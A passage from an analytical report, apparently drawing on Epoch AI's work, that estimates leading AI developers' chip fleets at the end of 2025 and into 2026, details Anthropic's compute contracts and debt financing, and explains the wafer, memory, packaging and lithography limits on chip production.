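OpenAI's cloud bill offers a different route to the same number. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. What matters is how fast it was spending on the last day of the year. If spending grows smoothly by a factor $g$ over a year whose total is $S$, the annual rate at the end of that year is

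$$R = S \times \frac{\ln g}{1 - 1/g}.$$

Here $g$ is 2.4, so $R$ is about 1.5 times the total, or $24 billion a year, which averages $2.8 million an hour. Dividing that by the hourly rental price of one H100e gives the size of the fleet.

Epoch AI's version of this calculation gives 1.64 million H100e, with a range of 1.14 to 2.41 million, which implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. Three-year rentals in August 2025 were a bit cheaper, at $1.30 to $1.60, and at those prices the same money would have rented 1.7 to 2.1 million H100e. The estimates based on spending and power agree well for the end of 2025 but less well for a year earlier, when spending gives 506,000 H100e and power gives 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power figure because it comes straight from OpenAI and doesn't require guessing how spending rose during the year.

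In its annual report, Nvidia mentions an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" that contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words. An OpenAI fleet of 1.74 million H100e would be about 13 per cent of everything Nvidia had sold, which is consistent with a meaningful contribution to revenue.

### Why DeepMind gets less than half of Google's chips

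Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but DeepMind probably had slightly less than OpenAI. This is partly because Google's fleet grew so fast in 2025 that only about 69 per cent of it, or 3.4 million H100e out of 5 million, was running at the end of the year.

The rest of the reason is that Google has many other uses for its chips. About half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI's central guess is that DeepMind's models take 35 per cent of that half, because businesses use Gemini through Google Cloud, and 57 per cent of the half that Google keeps for itself. DeepMind's part of the whole is then

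$$0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57 = 0.46,$$

and 46 per cent of 3.4 million is 1.58 million H100e.

If Google's AI compute is split evenly between cloud and internal use, DeepMind can have more than half of the total only if its part of the cloud half is larger than the part of the internal half that goes to Google's other work. That seems unlikely. The cloud half was roughly 1.7 million H100e. Anthropic probably sold more AI to businesses than Google did, and its entire inference fleet was likely under a million H100e, so Gemini's business customers are unlikely to have needed more than that. On the internal side, Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, and advertising and content recommendation seem to take around half of Meta's AI compute. Google also needs internal compute for search, translation, maps and self-driving cars.

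There is some evidence that DeepMind gets a larger allocation. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that it says mainly covers shared AI research. That is nearly 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development spending, and DeepMind's chips cost less, so DeepMind may well have had more research compute than OpenAI. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training takes 40 per cent of all Google's compute. Epoch AI notes that this is hard to reconcile with the even split, because training would take four-fifths of the internal half, leaving only a fifth for all other internal uses, including answering consumers' questions.

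Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share at 32 to 67 per cent. Google has never published the number, so the estimate is mostly an informed guess.

### Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI

Epoch AI bases its estimate for Anthropic on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Because OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, Epoch AI uses a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that about half of the power went to Trainium2 chips, which lowers Anthropic's average to 865 H100e per megawatt and gives an estimate of 1.19 million H100e.

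Estimates for Amazon's sites support a figure of about this size. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus had 470,000 H100e for Anthropic at the time, and that a second campus in Mississippi had about 200,000, probably also for Anthropic. Anthropic was also renting Nvidia chips and TPUs.

Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, 42 per cent of OpenAI's bill, although the memo implies that it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. The same calculation used for OpenAI puts Anthropic's spending at an annual rate of about $11 billion by the end of the year. With 1.19 million H100e, that is roughly $1 per H100e-hour, against $1.70 for OpenAI. The gap is surprisingly large, but Trainium2 is cheap, and spending may have jumped late in the year when the Indiana campus filled up. If Anthropic's price was close to OpenAI's, it had fewer than 0.8 million H100e, a little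 below the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

The estimate for Meta uses the same method as the one for DeepMind. About 1.7 million of Meta's 2.3 million H100 equivalents were running, and Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs used 52 per cent of them, plus a small amount of rented capacity. Epoch AI based this share on analysts' remarks and on SemiAnalysis, which attributes about half of the chips Meta added in 2025 to the lab. Meta said early that year that most of its capital expenditure would go to its core business, but this is weak evidence of how it divides its AI chips because much of that spending is unrelated to AI.

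SpaceXAI is the easiest of the five to estimate, since nearly all its chips were in two data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and the company has published their chip counts. The two sites held 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for smaller sites and rented chips, for a total of about 615,000. A newer version of its model gives 635,000, because it includes a one-in-three chance that some of the next 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 were already running.

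### Use in late 2026

Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after about $3 billion in the first and a reported $6 billion in the second. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also cites testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that put OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion.

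Forecasts from early in the year are already out of date. Kim (2026), in *the great compute crunch*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report in April that OpenAI and Anthropic expected to spend nearly $65 billion between them in 2026. Anthropic spent about $19 billion in the first three quarters, so if OpenAI spends what Brockman said, the two companies will pass that total even without counting Anthropic's fourth quarter.

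If OpenAI's spending tripled smoothly through 2026, its annual rate was about $55 billion in the middle of the third quarter. Anthropic's rate of $40 billion would then be nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's, up from 42 per cent for 2025 as a whole. Anthropic can afford this because its revenue has also grown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, so Anthropic spent about 60 per cent of it on compute.

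In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from 1.9 and 1.4 a year earlier. OpenAI would therefore add 3.1 to 4.1 gigawatts. If all the new capacity runs at the efficiency of a GB200, OpenAI would end the year with 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. Estimating from spending gives a slightly lower figure. A compute bill of $50 billion, triple the previous year's, implies a year-end rate of about $82 billion a year, which rents 5.5 million H100e at $1.70 an hour. But rental prices rose by about 30 per cent early in 2026, and if OpenAI paid the higher price on everything, it would have only 4.3 million.

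Anthropic's total is harder to pin down because its chips are so varied and because it has paid far more for some of them than for others. The deals that Epoch AI lists for 2026 give a starting point:

- Colossus 1, rented from SpaceX, has about 280,000 H100e.
- Amazon aimed to bring 1 gigawatt of Trainium online during the year, which at Trainium2's efficiency is about 750,000.
- Broadcom planned to deliver 1 gigawatt of TPUs, or some 600,000 chips, which is about 1.4 million H100e.

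These bring Anthropic's total to about 3.6 million, including the 1.19 million it had at the start but not CoreWeave, part of Colossus 2 or its other deals with Google. The forecast of 5 to 6 gigawatts would mean 3.9 to 6.8 million, depending on the chips. A total of 4 to 5 million seems most likely, provided that Amazon and Broadcom delivered on time.

About 39 million H100e should be running worldwide at the end of 2026, give or take several million. On that basis, OpenAI would have 11 to 17 per cent and Anthropic about 10 to 13 per cent. Together they had about 18 per cent a year earlier, so their combined share grows, but much less than their budgets do.

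SpaceXAI has had less compute for part of the year because SpaceX has leased chips to other developers. SpaceX's two sites held about 1.4 million H100e by the middle of 2026, but the Anthropic lease left only about 1.1 million for its own developers. In October SpaceX was due to start renting another 110,000 chips, around 280,000 H100e, to Google. Colossus 2 is still growing and may replace that capacity within months.

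Anthropic may also become a sizeable owner of AI chips. It ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres. So far little of this has appeared on its books. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Either another company formally owns the TPUs or most of the bill came later.

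### The largest owner and the largest user

| End of 2025 | Google, largest owner | OpenAI, probably the largest user |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 5.0 million H100e owned, about 3.4 million running | 1.74 million H100e running |
| Share of all chips sold | 25% | not comparable |
| Share of 16 million running | 21% | 11% |

Google's share falls from 25 to 21 per cent if only running chips are counted, because its fleet grew faster than the world's and more of it was still waiting to be installed. Epoch AI's May estimate, which assumed the same three-month installation delay for everyone, put Google at about 25 per cent and OpenAI at 10 to 15 per cent. Either way, the largest owner had about twice the share of the largest user.

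Google has probably kept its lead in 2026. In one quarter, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, close to 30 per cent of the computing power the whole industry sold in a similar period. Some of those TPUs went to Anthropic, whose order may take 10 to 20 per cent of the year's supply, but Google also buys roughly 9 per cent of Nvidia's output. Google's share of the computing power added this year is therefore likely to be around 30 per cent, a little above its share of the existing total.

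If Google had given DeepMind all the AI chips it was running at the end of 2025, the lab would have had about a fifth of the world's working AI compute, nearly twice OpenAI's share. Google would have had to cut off its cloud customers and shut down the systems that choose its advertisements, whose revenue pays for the chips.

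## How developers obtain chips they do not own

Developers that rent chips can get far more of them than their income would pay for. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres. Its revenue was then running at less than $9 billion a year, and it spent more on compute that year than it took in. By August 2026, outside investors had agreed to lend nearly all of the $50 billion to companies other than Anthropic.

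Developers obtain chips they do not own by committing to pay for compute over months or years. A company with more cash or better credit relies on that commitment to buy the chips or build the data center.

### Rental and minimum spending

The simplest arrangement is to rent by the month, as Anthropic does from SpaceX. Their original contract would have paid SpaceX nearly $45 billion through May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), but either side could end it with 90 days' notice. The companies have since enlarged the deal, and by October Forlini put the maximum at $120.5 billion through 2029. Google rents from SpaceX on similar terms, paying $920 million a month with the right to leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026).

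Compute costs more under short contracts. If Google's payment covers the 110,000 chips that SpaceX was due to hand over in October, Google pays about $4.50 per H100e-hour, while OpenAI's bill for 2025 implied about $1.70. Rental prices rose by only about 30 per cent early in 2026, so the short contract term probably explains much of the gap. Anthropic told investors that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under multi-year contracts (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill.

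A developer gets a lower price by promising a minimum spend over many years. If it spends less, it pays the difference, which the contracts call a true-up. Anthropic had to publish such terms in October, when it filed the prospectus for its share offering, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the cloud contracts as of the 2 November amendment. The SpaceX terms are in the last row.

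| Supplier | Amount | Period | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel for a breach, or cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
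| SpaceX | At most $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | Either side can leave at 90 days' notice after an initial period |

Spread evenly over their terms, Anthropic's guaranteed minimums at the three clouds total about $34 billion a year. The SpaceX contracts cover the compute Anthropic could lose most easily, yet they cost more, at about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered everything.

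Anthropic's own data centres belong to a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic bears the cost of the chips and other equipment. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts that share at around 80 per cent of what a data centre costs. Forlini gives the rent on the programme's five-year leases as $125.2 billion. Chipmakers sometimes help customers pay for their chips. AMD, for instance, is to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic alongside a deal for 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, according to Forkast.

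### Borrowing for a gigawatt of Google chips

The best-documented financing is the one behind Anthropic's Google TPUs, which Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes in detail. The chips cost about $35 billion. AI XPV Platform, a new company created only for this transaction (a special purpose vehicle), borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Lenders led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, with Blackstone and several global banks, committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 gigawatt of TPUs. They pay it out in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the hardware that secures it.

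Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans. The lenders come in three groups:

- The A1 group lends $6 billion at 1 percentage point above the yield on US government bonds.
- The A2 group lends $24 billion at 5.75 per cent.
- The B group lends $4.5 billion at 8.5 per cent, and gets its money back only after the other two.

Broadcom, which sells the chips, guarantees the first two groups, $30 billion in all, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying just after the vehicle had drawn all $34.5 billion, and the racks then sold for half of that. The A1 and A2 lenders would take the whole $17.25 billion from the sale and Broadcom would owe them the other $12.75 billion. The B lenders would lose everything. They get something back from a sale only if the racks fetch more than $30 billion, or 87 per cent of the debt, which is a lot to hope for from used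 chips. (Broadcom could also take over the lease and keep the racks running.)

The $4.5 billion is therefore fairly direct evidence of how much investors will lend against Anthropic's own promise, and at what price. Epoch AI notes that the 2.75-percentage-point gap between A2 and B overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the B lenders are also repaid last.

The cost to Anthropic can be approximated with the standard formula for a loan repaid in equal yearly instalments. For a debt $D$, an interest rate $r$ and $n$ years, the yearly payment is

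$$P = \frac{rD}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}.$$

With government bonds at around 4 per cent, the average rate across the three groups is about 6 per cent. If the rent repays the $34.5 billion debt in full over five years, payments come to about $8.2 billion a year. They would be about $8.8 billion if every lender had charged 8.5 per cent, so Broadcom's guarantee saves Anthropic at most about 7 per cent on its rent. The guarantee's greater value is probably that lenders would not have put up $30 billion without it.

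An annual bill of $8.2 billion would have equalled nearly all of Anthropic's revenue when the company announced the programme, but it is about an eighth of revenue at the level of the third quarter of 2026.

Under this structure, Anthropic can use the chips but pays more than an owner would. A gigawatt of TPUv7 chips is roughly 1.4 million H100e, so the racks cost up to $25,000 per H100e. Google pays Broadcom about $5,200 per H100e for the bare chips. The rest of the rack accounts for part of the difference, but Anthropic still pays somewhat more than the roughly $20,000 per H100e that Meta pays for complete Nvidia systems.

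Broadcom also lends to Anthropic, through notes of up to $42 billion that cover Anthropic's chip rent (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The 9 per cent interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so each dollar borrowed becomes $1.54 of debt after five years.

### Borrowing for the buildings

The racks need somewhere to go, and Anthropic's partner for this is Fluidstack, a cloud start-up. At each of five sites, a separate project company borrows money, builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Epoch AI lists about $15.2 billion of debt for 1.43 gigawatts:

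| Site | Developer | IT power | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

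Google backs the leases at these sites, as Broadcom does for the chips. If Fluidstack stops paying at Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf. The lenders still charge 7.75 per cent at Lake Mariner, two percentage points more than the A2 lenders charge for the TPUs, probably because the buildings must be finished before any rent arrives. Fluidstack's lease runs for ten years, twice as long as the lease on the TPUs, so the building will need new chips and a paying user halfway through.

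TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 used to specialise in mining bitcoin, which left them with large power connections. Anthropic could therefore add capacity in several places at once instead of waiting for one company to find all the power.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic's compute commitments have grown quickly. In December 2025 it told investors that it would spend $180 billion on rented servers by 2029. In an amendment to its prospectus on 10 November 2026, it reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, almost all for compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic expects nearly all the rest to fall due between 2031 and 2045. After the first 12 months, payments average about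 $117 billion a year until the end of 2030.

The total includes spending that Anthropic could cancel. In October, before the latest increases, Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts. Anthropic could cancel 30 per cent of that, mostly in the SpaceX deal. Totals for the major suppliers include all $120.5 billion of that deal, but both agreements could be over by the end of May 2027. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX at most $25 billion from October 2026 until then.

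OpenAI's figures are plans it has given to investors, because it has not published a prospectus with this much detail. In *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, a Chinese report on research by the news site The Information, 龙 (2026) says that OpenAI aims to have 30 gigawatts by 2030 and in August expected to spend about $750 billion on compute before then, up from an earlier forecast of $665 billion. Thirty gigawatts is nearly twice what all the world's running AI chips needed at the end of 2025. OpenAI's suppliers include Oracle, Microsoft and CoreWeave. The same report gives Anthropic at least 14.8 gigawatts from deals since October 2025, on top of the 1 to 2 gigawatts it already had.

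OpenAI's figure is a target for a particular date, while Anthropic's is the total of its signed contracts, and it keeps signing more. The figures are therefore not enough to conclude that OpenAI will have nearly twice Anthropic's compute in 2030.

### How much control a contract gives

A developer that signs a contract for a gigawatt of compute may not control all of it, for several reasons. The SpaceX contracts show the most obvious one, which is that the supplier may end the contract. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that SpaceX could give notice as soon as compute became scarce enough, then offer the same chips back at two or three times the price. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that the notice clause works in both directions, since SpaceX's income would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap.

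Anthropic would lose more than SpaceX if their arrangement ended during a shortage, although Musk is right that the terms are symmetrical on paper. SpaceX could find another tenant or use the chips for its own models, while Anthropic would have three months to replace them. At the price Google seems to pay, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 940,000 H100e, or around a fifth of the 4 to 5 million that Anthropic probably has at the end of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors quote Musk as writing in May, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." The October terms give Anthropic more time, because neither side can give notice on the second agreement before March 2027, so it cannot end before late May 2027.

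Palihapitiya's prediction also depends on newly elected Democratic governors slowing data centre construction. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, campaigned for a pause on approving new data centres. If she and others follow through, anyone who already has working chips will be better able to raise prices.

Late delivery is a more ordinary problem. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chip capacity it rents from others was arriving later than planned, and Anthropic's contract with Microsoft had only just begun. TeraWulf will hand over a 401-megawatt campus in Kentucky during 2027 and 2028, under a 20-year lease to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts at least 47 large American data centre projects that were delayed, opposed or withdrawn during the year, and cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein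 that only about 35 per cent of the planned pipeline is credible. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been looking for sites of just 20 to 30 megawatts to fill the gap, according to Uko (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*.

Parekh describes Anthropic's payments as fixed even though construction can be delayed. That is true of capacity that Anthropic has received but does not use, and less true of capacity that never arrives. Cloud companies generally collect payment only as they deliver each block, and Microsoft's contract lets Anthropic drop late blocks. Anthropic also has a way out of a $45 billion contract with the neocloud Nscale, tied to a large project in West Virginia. A delay therefore reduces Anthropic's compute more than it hurts its finances, and cancelling a contract does not restore its lost share of the world's compute.

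The big cloud companies also compete with the developers they supply. Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that it had asked them for more capacity than they were willing to provide, and warned that they might "prioritize their own compute needs", as quoted by Forlini. This was one of its reasons for starting Anthropic Direct.

Anthropic may not control all the chips that run Claude, just as OpenAI does not control the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. Amazon sells Claude to business customers through Bedrock, its platform for AI models (Fortune, 2026), and Microsoft and Google also sell it. If the cloud companies decide which chips serve those customers, any estimate of Anthropic's gigawatts that includes those chips overstates the compute Anthropic can move to research.

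Anthropic decides how to use the compute it rents directly. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Anthropic has also built software that assigns each job to whichever supplier's chips suit it best, which makes the loss of any one supplier somewhat easier to absorb.

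### Whether money will be the limit

Epoch AI thinks finance is unlikely to stop the growth of frontier compute in the near term. Lenders arranged much of the money for Anthropic's $50 billion programme in early 2026, before its revenue rose sharply, so the deal is a good test of how much they will lend against expected growth. They also lent $4.5 billion with no guarantee from Broadcom. Anthropic's revenue has since multiplied, and Forkast mentions a preliminary $36 billion deal structured like the first.

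Anthropic also has plenty of cash. It has raised $141 billion and, by Mowshowitz's count, still had $131 billion of it in October. Including undrawn credit, it had $146.7 billion at the end of September, about twice what it owes for compute over the following year. In November it set terms for selling up to $64 billion of shares, plus a separate $26 billion placement. Its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million is poor evidence of financial strain, because it included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme.

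About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future business under signed contracts. Two customers supplied around a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline.

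If Anthropic's growth stopped altogether, the $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments it held in September would run out in roughly early 2029. In the third quarter it took in $17.0 billion, a rate of $68 billion a year, while its costs other than compute, excluding donation charges, ran at about $23 billion a year. If both stayed constant while it paid what it has promised for compute, it would lose about $26 billion in the first year and about $72 billion a year after that. If revenue halved, the money would run out in roughly the middle of 2028. These estimates leave out the share sale and assume nobody cancels the SpaceX contracts, so the true dates would probably be later.

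A developer must do more than stay solvent to keep its share of the world's compute. The world total grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the developer has to keep signing larger contracts, and lenders would refuse to finance those long before it ran out of cash. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that a company that orders too little compute loses customers to its rivals, while one that orders too much cannot pay for it. He said that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its expected growth.

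The guarantees may run out before the lenders' money does. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, chips for 20 gigawatts would cost up to $690 billion, and buildings at the Fluidstack price would add $210 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion as in the first deal, its guarantees would total up to $580 billion, less any repayments on the early deals. Its revenue from AI chips in 2025 was about $20 billion.

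Such guarantees also tend to fail when lenders need them most. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic might stop paying its rent in the same months that Broadcom and Google lost sales, and the racks that secure the loans would be worth less because others would be selling too. Some investor funding would also shrink. Google, for example, can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets.

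For the next year or so, the evidence favours Epoch AI's view. Anthropic has the cash to cover its bills and complains that suppliers would not sell it enough compute. From late 2027, when its payments rise to around $117 billion a year, its ability to keep expanding depends on revenue that its customers have not promised. Easy credit does not favour any one developer, since the lenders who financed Anthropic's TPUs designed their platform for OpenAI too.

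## What limits chip production and how suppliers ration it

Lenders committed $34.5 billion to Anthropic's Google chips in a single deal, but the factories that make such chips take two to three years to build. Until new ones open, extra money mostly affects who gets the chips that already exist. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens from AI models was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is rough because it relies on Google's token counts and one outside estimate for all providers, but the gap is wide enough that suppliers have had to choose among their customers.

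### From wafer to finished chip

A chip factory, or fab, prints many copies of a chip at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. The newest designs use its 3-nanometre process, which TSMC also uses to make processors for phones and servers.

Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Advanced packaging, the last step, joins the memory to the processor closely enough for data to move quickly between them. TSMC does most of this work too, with a technique called CoWoS.

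Dylan Patel is the founder of SemiAnalysis, which tracks these supply chains. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), he estimated what it takes to make one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips. The table combines his estimates with current output. All the figures come from analysts and reporters, not from the manufacturers' accounts.

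| Stage | Needed for 1 GW of Rubin chips | Current output | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | 55,000 at 3 nm and 6,000 at 5 nm | Roughly 150,000 a month at 3 nm | Two to three years for a new fab |
| DRAM, including HBM | 170,000 wafers | About 1.3 million wafers a month at Samsung and SK hynix | About two years, with the next large fabs due in late 2027 or 2028 |
| Advanced packaging | Every chip | Sold out through 2026 | Faster than a fab; TSMC's capacity grew 2.5-fold in 2024 |
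| Lithography machines | About 3.5 machines working for a year | About 70 new machines a year | About 80 in 2027 and 100 a year by 2030 |

Dwarkesh Patel offered a guess at TSMC's 3-nanometre output during the interview. If it is about right, using all of that output for Rubin chips would supply some 33 gigawatts a year and leave nothing for phones.

Memory is currently the tightest stage of chip production. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) reports that Samsung has sold all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it will make in 2027. SK hynix says customers have effectively claimed its output through 2029, including volumes still under negotiation. They are asking for more than twice what it can supply.

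The memory shortage goes back to 2023, when memory makers were losing money and stopped building fabs. Models that reason at length need much more memory, but prices took about a year to reflect this, and memory makers took another three to six months to start building. Until the new fabs are ready, they can only convert existing lines, and a wafer of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) yields only a third to a quarter as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. Ordinary DRAM is a poor substitute because it delivers at most about 128 gigabytes a second along the same length of chip edge where HBM delivers 2,500, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

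Packaging was the main limit a few years ago and is still tight. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity is sold out through 2026, according to upcurious's newsletter *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* *South Korea Announces US$950 Billion AI Semiconductor Cooperation* (2026), from the market researcher TrendForce, also lists packaging as a key constraint. But packaging lines are much simpler than fabs, so TSMC can add them sooner.

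### The machines behind the fabs

Logic and memory fabs both use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the finest layers of a chip. Each machine costs $300 million to $400 million, and no other company makes a comparable one.

A 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so 55,000 wafers need 1.1 million passes. Adding the 5-nanometre and memory wafers brings the total to about 2 million passes per gigawatt. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, so the number of machines needed for a gigawatt a year is

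$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{75 \times 8{,}760 \times 0.9} \approx 3.4,$$

which Dylan Patel rounds to 3.5.

The world has 250 to 300 EUV machines. Making 30 gigawatts of AI chips a year takes about 105 of them, so they don't yet limit production. Many of the others make chips for phones and PCs, and AI chips can use that capacity for a while. Dylan Patel expects fab space to be the main limit in 2026 and 2027, and EUV machines to become the main limit in 2028 or 2029.

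After that, output can grow only as fast as ASML delivers new machines. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 70 new machines raise yearly output by 20 gigawatts, and 100 raise it by 29. In a later interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel forecast that the world would add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027, about 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. On that forecast, yearly additions grow by 67 per cent in 2027 but only 40 per cent in 2028, before allowing for better chips. The figure of 3.5 is somewhat too high for later years because it leaves out improvements in ASML's machines, whose capabilities have more than doubled since the first models.

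### Why threefold growth is temporary

In a short essay on the developers' compute, Dwarkesh Patel splits its roughly threefold yearly growth into three factors. Better chips contribute 1.4, new fabs 1.2, and AI's growing share of leading-edge wafers 1.8:

$$1.4 \times 1.2 \times 1.8 \approx 3.0.$$

Epoch AI estimates that chip sales have recently grown 2.5-fold, so one of the factors may be a little high for the whole industry.

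The third factor, AI's share of wafers, cannot keep growing because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers to rise from 60 to 86 per cent by the end of 2027. That is a 1.43-fold increase, whereas another 1.8-fold increase would have required 108 per cent. With 1.43 in place of 1.8, output grows 2.4-fold. Going from 86 to 100 per cent would add a one-time factor of 1.16. After that, growth would come only from better chips and new fabs, at 1.4 × 1.2, or about 1.7-fold a year.

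This limit applies to one process, and TSMC has a newer one at 2 nanometres. Apple is moving its phone processors to it, which frees 3-nanometre wafers for AI. AI chips could later take 2-nanometre wafers from phones too. The third factor may therefore last somewhat beyond 2027, but it would be smaller, since AI already takes most of the advanced wafers.

In April 2025, AI 2027 projected a similar long-run growth rate from quite different assumptions. It expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and production, measured by chip area, to grow 1.65-fold, for total growth of about 2.25-fold a year. It assumed that packaging and HBM would limit production. Each would double every year, but harder manufacturing would reduce that twofold growth by a factor of 1.2.

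AI 2027 forecast that wafer supply would not limit AI chip production until after 2027. AI chips used at most 3 per cent of TSMC's combined 5- and 3-nanometre capacity in 2023, and AI 2027 expected them to need no more than about 40 per cent by 2027. That was probably too low if AI already takes 60 per cent of 3-nanometre wafers, though the two percentages cover different sets of processes. The forecast of 25 million H100e made in 2026 was also a little low, since the current sales trend gives about 29 million. AI 2027 expected wafer limits to cut growth in chip production to 1.25-fold a year after 2027. Multiplied by 1.35, that gives total growth of 1.69-fold a year, almost exactly what remains of Dwarkesh Patel's three factors.

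These rates are for yearly output, and growth in the stock slows later. If output growth fell suddenly from 2.5-fold to 1.7-fold a year, the stock would still double in the first year and grow about 1.8-fold in the second.

Slower growth makes existing chips more valuable to their owner. In the earlier example of two imaginary developers, one with many old chips and the other buying heavily, the heavy buyer was ahead within a year at threefold growth. At 1.7-fold growth, it has 22 per cent of the stock after one year, compared with its rival's 28 per cent, and takes the lead only during the second year. A developer that wants a dominant share is therefore better off buying heavily before growth slows.

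### Why high prices act slowly

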